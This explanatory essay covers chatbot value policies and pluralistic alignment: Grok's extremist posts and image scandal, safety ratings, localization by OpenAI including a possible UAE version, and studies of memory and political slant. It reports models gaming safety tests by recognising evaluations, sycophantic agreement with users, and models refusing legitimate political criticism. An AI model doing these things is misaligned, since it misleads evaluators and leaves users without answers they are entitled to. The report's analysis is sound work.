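On July 8, 2025, Grok praised Hitler in posts on X, called itself "MechaHitler" and made insinuations about people with Jewish surnames. Its developer, then called xAI, deleted posts and apologized. The company blamed a change that was live for 16 hours and led Grok to echo extremist views in users' posts. Grok's instructions at the time also included not being afraid to offend politically correct people.

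A Turkish court blocked some of Grok's posts for insulting President Erdoğan, and a Polish minister said he would report Grok's developer, xAI, to the European Commission. But less than a week after the posts, the Pentagon announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

The second scandal did more direct harm. It involved sexualized images of real women and children, which led to temporary bans in Southeast Asia and, in January 2026, to investigations by Britain's communications regulator, California's attorney general and the European Commission. The company first restricted the image tool to paying customers, then blocked edits that put real people in revealing clothes.

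These cases are the clearest evidence that a popular, less restricted chatbot can be less safe. But someone who switched from ChatGPT to Grok for its politics and used it to discuss taxes did not add to the harm. The harm came from people who wanted the images and were probably attracted by the missing safeguard.

Formal ratings also put Grok's developer behind its main rivals. In December 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave xAI a D, the same grade as Meta and DeepSeek. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, and Google DeepMind got a C. The grades cover company practices such as risk assessment and disclosure, not how often Grok helps with a weapon. SpaceXAI has also released several new versions of Grok since then.

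### Relaxed about politics, strict about weapons

A company can loosen one part of its value policy without changing the rest. For example, it can make a model more willing to argue against immigration by changing the political training examples and keeping those about nerve gas. OpenAI did something similar in an earlier Model Spec, which allowed more discussion of controversial topics but kept the company's red lines.

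Conversely, Kimi K3 was among the more pro-China models in Ozerov's ranking, but its safeguards did not stop it from attacking a simulated network. Its developer had evidently been more careful about politics than about hacking, so a model's political strictness is a poor guide to whether it will help with a crime.

A careless change by a developer can weaken a model's refusals of both contested and dangerous requests. Local training seems to have weakened refusals of every kind in the Swedish model, and most uncensored models comply with both types of request. Hate speech is a particular problem because it lies between politics and severe harm. A developer may tell a model to be less politically correct to get blunter opinions about taxes, but in Grok's case such an instruction may have contributed to praise of Hitler.

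### Who writes the test

Many of these evaluations come from people with an interest in the result. According to NIST, CAISI's parent agency, US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said when CAISI published its DeepSeek tests that they made clear that "American AI dominates", and he called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. His enthusiasm doesn't make the measurements wrong, and the joint work with Britain on Kimi K3 makes them easier to trust. But an agency with this mission has less reason to look for areas where American models do worse.

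The choice of questions affects the results even if the tester is careful. Ozerov counted an answer as pro-China if, among other things, it described the Chinese government positively from a Western liberal-democratic perspective. A Chinese regulator would score many of the same answers the opposite way. A more balanced test would also ask American models about subjects that embarrass the US government.

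The form of the question can matter as much. When Ozerov forced models to answer only yes or no, some results changed substantially, and the models more often reasoned about which answer the tester expected.

Developers' own results could fill some gaps, but Chinese companies publish few of them. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 releases by nine companies and found published safety results for the specific model in only 31 cases. Nine of those releases had a result by launch. The companies may have tested more models in private, and the count treats minor variants and flagship models equally. Without a matching count for American companies, we also can't tell from the 3.6% how far behind the Chinese companies are.

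Models can also behave better when they recognize a test. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro could tell when they were being evaluated. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models had almost none of this awareness a few months earlier and had since nearly caught up with American ones. Safety scores for both groups may therefore be too high, and the ranking could be wrong if one group detects tests better than the other.

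## Alternatives to one policy for everyone

A company that loses users over its chatbot's values could keep its safeguards but vary how the chatbot answers contested questions. Such variation is one aim of pluralistic alignment, which *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) contrasts with training every model towards a "Silicon Valley default". Companies already vary answers by adapting chatbots to particular countries and by letting them remember individual users.

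### One question, three kinds of answer

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three forms of pluralism. Suppose people ask a chatbot whether doctors should be allowed to help terminally ill patients die. In an invented country, 60% of people say yes, 30% say no and 10% are unsure.

An "Overton" model shows everyone the range of reasonable views. The name comes from the Overton window, a political science term for the ideas the public finds acceptable at a given time. The model's reply to a question about assisted dying would cover the patient's right to choose, the fear that sick people would feel pressure to die, and religious objections to taking a life. Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if the evidence for it is suggestive but inconclusive, or if a large part of the population agrees with it. They suggest surveying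 people, grouping similar answers and keeping those with enough support. If developers define the window badly, the model may present a fringe claim as the equal of a well-supported one.

A "steerable" model adopts a perspective that the user chooses. A Catholic could ask for an answer in line with Church teaching, and a libertarian for one that puts individual choice first. This can lead to stereotyping, because a model that answers "as a Catholic" may ignore how much Catholics disagree with each other.

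A "distributional" model gives each answer as often as people in a chosen population do. If 1,000 people asked, it would say yes to about 600 of them. To measure how far a model is from this goal, let *p*ᵢ be the share of people who give answer *i* and *q*ᵢ the share of the model's replies that give it. Then

gap = ½ (|*p*₁ − *q*₁| + |*p*₂ − *q*₂| + …).

If the model says yes 90% of the time, no 5% and unsure 5%, the gap is ½ (30 + 25 + 5) = 30 points, so 30% of its replies would have to change to match the country. A model that matched perfectly would help a researcher try out a survey, but it would be an odd adviser, because someone who asked once would get one view at random. It would also repeat harmful opinions as often as people hold them, unless the developer excluded those first.

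Only the steerable form gives different users different policies. An Overton model can satisfy more people than today's chatbots do while applying the same policy to everyone.

Simple methods seem to work about as well as elaborate ones. Modular Pluralism combines the outputs of several models, each trained on a particular community, into one reply. *VITAL* (2025), a test on health questions, found that plain instructions to an ordinary model produced a fuller range of views than Modular Pluralism did. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a way to train a single small model to present several views without using other models, so developers can build one at low cost.

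### OpenAI's rules for localization

On February 6, 2026, OpenAI published its rules for adapting models to particular countries in *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere*. Its first pilot, a version of ChatGPT for Estonian students that follows the local curriculum, was uncontroversial.

| What might change | OpenAI's rule | Where OpenAI promises it |
|---|---|---|
| Help with severe harm, such as terrorism or persecution | Never allowed | Every deployment |
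| Manipulation, or weakening people's part in civic life | Never allowed | Every deployment |
| Substance and balance of facts | Must stay the same | Its own consumer products, such as ChatGPT |
| Language and tone | May vary | Its own consumer products |
| Information left out because of a law | Each reply must state what kind of information is missing and why | Its own consumer products |
| Information added | Each reply must identify it | Its own consumer products |

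These rules allow less variation than the word "localization" suggests. Jordanians and Finns would get the same facts with the same balance, but in different languages and perhaps with different levels of formality. Someone who finds ChatGPT too secular might therefore notice little change.

Language and substance can also be hard to separate. The choice between "East Sea" and "Sea of Japan", for example, involves both.

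### A ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates

A version of ChatGPT for the United Arab Emirates is a much harder case. On the day OpenAI published the rules, Albergotti (2026), in *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version*, reported that OpenAI was working on it with G42, an AI conglomerate whose chairman is the UAE president's brother and national security adviser. The chatbot would speak the local Arabic dialect and might restrict some content. One person who had worked on the project said the UAE hoped it would follow a political line consistent with the monarchy's.

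OpenAI officials told Albergotti that the version was for the government's own use. Ordinary ChatGPT would remain available to residents, with a notice when the law prevented an answer. In Albergotti's example, someone who asks about gay rights in a country that bans promoting them might read that the request breaks the law there. Such a notice would satisfy OpenAI's rule on omissions.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI's rules would allow the government version. A chatbot that defended the monarchy would probably change the balance of facts, but OpenAI's promise to keep that balance covers the products it offers directly to consumers, so it may not apply here. The ban on manipulation applies everywhere and could rule out a chatbot that steered people away from criticizing their rulers. However, OpenAI decides what counts as manipulation, so it would be judging a product made for its own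 customer, the UAE.

OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE* had earlier named the UAE as the first partner in a programme "rooted in democratic values". *The Myth of “Democratic AI”* in The Preamble, written before the February rules, warned that localization could come to mean carrying out governments' preferences instead of protecting people's rights.

Nine months after the talks became public, Sam Altman went to Abu Dhabi to sign four agreements. They cover government services, the national oil company, a state investment fund, and a five-year effort to spread AI through government, business and education, according to the state news agency's text, carried by Gulf News as *Sheikh Khaled meets Sam Altman, witnesses signing of agreements with OpenAI* (2026). *OpenAI Abu Dhabi deals put AI to work on permits and investments* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes the first government project, in which OpenAI's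 models help officials check food import applications against the rules, and the officials make the final decisions.

Neither report mentions a tailored chatbot or limits on political content. The partners may have dropped the Emirati version, may still be working on it, or may plan to include it in the five-year agreement. The announced projects are about efficiency, and the permit checks run on chips inside the UAE, which suits a government that wants control over its data. The education part deserves the closest attention, because a chatbot that followed a political line would affect pupils far more than food importers.

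### Restrictions that cross borders

A rule about disclosing omissions works only if the company knows what its model leaves out. The Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's decisions about what people may post, tested ten models from six companies by asking them for flyers and poems that criticized governments and leaders. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* reports that the models refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech, compared with 14% of requests about countries that allow it.

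The Board sent its requests from an Australian internet address, so no Thai or Saudi law applied to the person asking. Yet Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer against the King of Thailand, citing Thailand's law against insulting him. A uniform policy can therefore impose one country's speech limits on everyone, while a version openly tailored to that country would not.

The Board could not determine the cause. Companies may have trained the models to be careful about protests that could get people arrested, or the models may have learned the restrictions from their training text. The models' own explanations did not help, because some models cited a rule against criticizing named leaders and then wrote flyers attacking Donald Trump and King Charles.

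What a filter removes is easier for a company to disclose than a trained habit, which the company may not have noticed. The Board wants companies to look for such habits, publish governments' requests to change answers, and tell users which country's restriction affected a reply. Publishing the requests would be the most useful of these in the Emirati case, because outsiders could then compare what the government asked for with what OpenAI's rules allow.

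### What ChatGPT's memory does to political answers

ChatGPT also adapts to individuals by drawing on their earlier conversations, even if they never asked it to remember anything. Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project tested whether this changes its political answers. In the four days before the November 2026 midterms, the researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in five states with close Senate races. Participants told the researchers which party they supported, but the researchers did not pass this on to ChatGPT.

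A browser extension put each question to the participant's own ChatGPT account four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. One question was how tariffs had affected the country, and another was whom to vote for if the cost of living mattered most. ChatGPT's answers to the same question vary, so comparing the two answers without memory showed how much variation was due to chance. Two AI judges, who didn't know which answers had used memory, scored each one from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans).

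With memory on, answers moved towards the user's party by an average of 0.10 standard deviations. That is about 0.08 points on the judges' scale, which is six points wide, as calculated from the project's figures. If the shift is the same for both parties, memory moves the answers given to a Democrat and a Republican about 0.17 points further apart.

These results are preliminary, and the researchers say the numbers may change. The study may also understate how much ChatGPT adapts, because ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and approximate location even with memory off.

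The shift came mainly from what the answers emphasized, and the researchers found no substantial differences in tone or sources. Even a small shift is awkward for OpenAI, whose rules say that personalization must not override objectivity. It may not break the rule, but it affects the objectivity that OpenAI promised to protect.

If an answer starts left of centre, as most of ChatGPT's did in the Washington Post's test, moving it slightly towards the user's own politics could make it more balanced for a Republican but more one-sided for a Democrat.

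So far, a chatbot's political answers seem to depend far more on which company made it than on its memory of the user, though the two studies behind this comparison measured different things. In Convovo's midterm test, GPT mostly named Democrats and Grok mostly named Republicans. Critics fear that personalization will divide people politically, but rival uniform policies can evidently divide voters without it.

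### The pull towards agreement

A model can agree more directly with a user who states an opinion. *From Sycophantic Consensus to Pluralistic Repair* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and Jirotka, 2026) argues that training on people's ratings rewards agreement, so a model may seem pluralistic only because it repeats each user's view. In the example about assisted dying, a model that always agreed with the person asking would say yes to 60% of people and no to 30%. The gap between its answers and the country's opinions would be zero, but no user would have met an opposing argument.

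Vishwarupe and colleagues want a model to change its position when the user offers a new argument, but not when the user merely insists. In a small test on contested questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-4o, both now old models, tended to follow the user's view and scored poorly on changing position for good reasons. The researchers acknowledge that somebody has to decide which reasons are good.

Flattery also makes it harder to interpret evidence about trust. *Beyond the Monolithic Interface* (Ghosh, Kashif and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Cheng and colleagues in which flattering chatbots endorsed users' opinions almost 50% more than other people did. Users preferred these chatbots and trusted them more. If users trusted a personalized chatbot more, the company would have to check whether it served their values better or just agreed with them more.

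Ghosh and colleagues suggest showing several characters with different outlooks side by side. If a user asked about assisted dying, a hospice nurse, a disability campaigner and a civil libertarian might each give a short answer. Users would see the disagreement without having to choose a side first, though some who wanted a single answer would surely find three tiresome.

### Training on people who disagree

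A company can also change whose judgments it trains the model on. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate replies to prompts about gender. They used an uncensored model to write the replies so that some would be offensive. They then trained copies of seven models on different groups' ratings.

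Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and models trained on men's ratings produced more toxic replies than those trained on women's. Models trained on conservatives' ratings scored lower for emotional awareness than those trained on liberals' ratings. These differences between models were small, at about 3 to 5 percentage points.

An AI judge, GPT-4o-mini, scored all the models by a single standard. If conservatives and liberals mean different things by emotional awareness, a model could do well by conservatives' standard and still score worse. The study shows that a model's behaviour depends on its raters, but it can't establish that one group's ratings make a better model.

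The method of combining ratings mattered more than who gave them.

| How the researchers combined the ratings | Fall in toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged the ratings for each reply | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Used one rater's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only replies on which all raters agreed | 0.039 |

The data only partly support Ali and colleagues' conclusion that disagreement contains useful information and that including more people makes models safer. Averaging the ratings hides disagreement, yet it worked almost as well as keeping every rating. Requiring full agreement did badly, but this may be because it would discard about 85% of the replies, leaving too little data.

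However, the researchers found that toxicity fell less when they trained for two values at once. Training against toxicity alone lowered the toxicity score by 0.243, while training for both low toxicity and emotional awareness lowered it by 0.159, about a third less. The combined training improved emotional awareness, but not significantly more than training against toxicity alone did.

People disagree about what is offensive, so they also disagree about which replies about gender count as less toxic and therefore safer. Ali and colleagues did not test whether using different raters would make a model more willing to help with a weapon.

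### A fixed core and a variable remainder

Sorensen and colleagues would let users customize models only within guardrails. A company could apply the same rules on severe harm, factual accuracy and disclosure to everyone, and let users choose the rest, such as tone, adult fiction, or the viewpoint the model argues from. OpenAI's localization rules already resemble this, but they allow less variation.

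In the break-even test, the aim is to lower *m*, the share of users who leave for a less safe system, without raising *b*, the harm caused by those who stay. Whether *b* rises depends partly on how the company makes the changes. An instruction about tone doesn't change the model's parameters, but further training can weaken refusals, as it seems to have done in the Thai and Swedish models. According to Albergotti, OpenAI uses further training to adapt ChatGPT to local markets, so it would need to repeat its safety tests on every national version.

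Ali and colleagues trained models on liberals' or conservatives' ratings of emotional awareness and found no significant effect on toxicity. A developer can apparently change one trait without much changing another, at least for traits like these.

People can also exploit options. If a chatbot discusses attacks on software more freely with security professionals, criminals will claim to be security professionals. A choice between a religious and a secular outlook carries much less risk, because neither requires the chatbot to share dangerous information.

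### Someone still has to draw the line

Every form of pluralism still requires the developer to choose which views are reasonable, which perspectives users can select, or which population the model should match. Suppose 8% of people hold some view on assisted dying. An Overton model would include that view if the developer set the minimum support at 5% and omit it if the minimum were 10%, and no survey can determine which minimum is right.

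Mushkani (2026), in *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses*, distinguishes a system that produces varied answers from one whose rules the people affected can challenge. In one of Mushkani's cases, 30 community organizations spent two years helping train an image generator to design better public spaces. Participants proposed 634 ideas, which workshops reduced to six criteria, including safety and comfort. Majority votes between pairs of images then became the training data. People preferred the new model's images more often than the old one's, but they frequently had no preference. Training that relies on a winner from each pair can make little use of that answer, even if it means that the choice depends on who will use the space.

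Defenders of a fixed core can reply that the objection applies even more strongly to a uniform policy, because the company then settles every contested question instead of only some. But with a fixed core, the company still has just as much power over the questions it does settle, and localization also lets it decide which governments' requests to grant. Mushkani proposes giving the people affected a way to contest and revise the rules. It is hard to see how a company could do that safely in a country where criticizing the government is illegal.

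### Whether variety would keep users

Nobody has shown that any of these alternatives stops people from leaving. Ghosh and colleagues note that researchers mostly evaluate pluralistic methods with automated scores or expert judgments, and rarely with real users.

The closest evidence favours showing everyone the range of views. Americans became slightly more interested in chatbots that had been told to be neutral, and students trusted a balanced chatbot at least as much as one that agreed with them. Both results support improving the uniform policy more than they support separate policies for different users.

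There is less evidence for the other approaches. The Princeton researchers measured the slant of ChatGPT's answers but did not measure whether memory made people trust it more or use it longer. OpenAI's announcement gives no results from the Estonian pilot. Abu Dhabi's five-year agreement suggests that local arrangements can help keep a government as a customer, but the published terms concern services and computing, so they are weak evidence that adapting values helped keep this one.

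Localization could cause the switching it is meant to prevent. Albergotti points out that people in countries with strict censorship may turn to open models that run on their own computers without restrictions. A resident who asks about gay rights and gets a legal notice has a good reason to download such a model. Albergotti also expects AI companies to get plenty of business from people who want to be more productive and don't ask politically sensitive questions.
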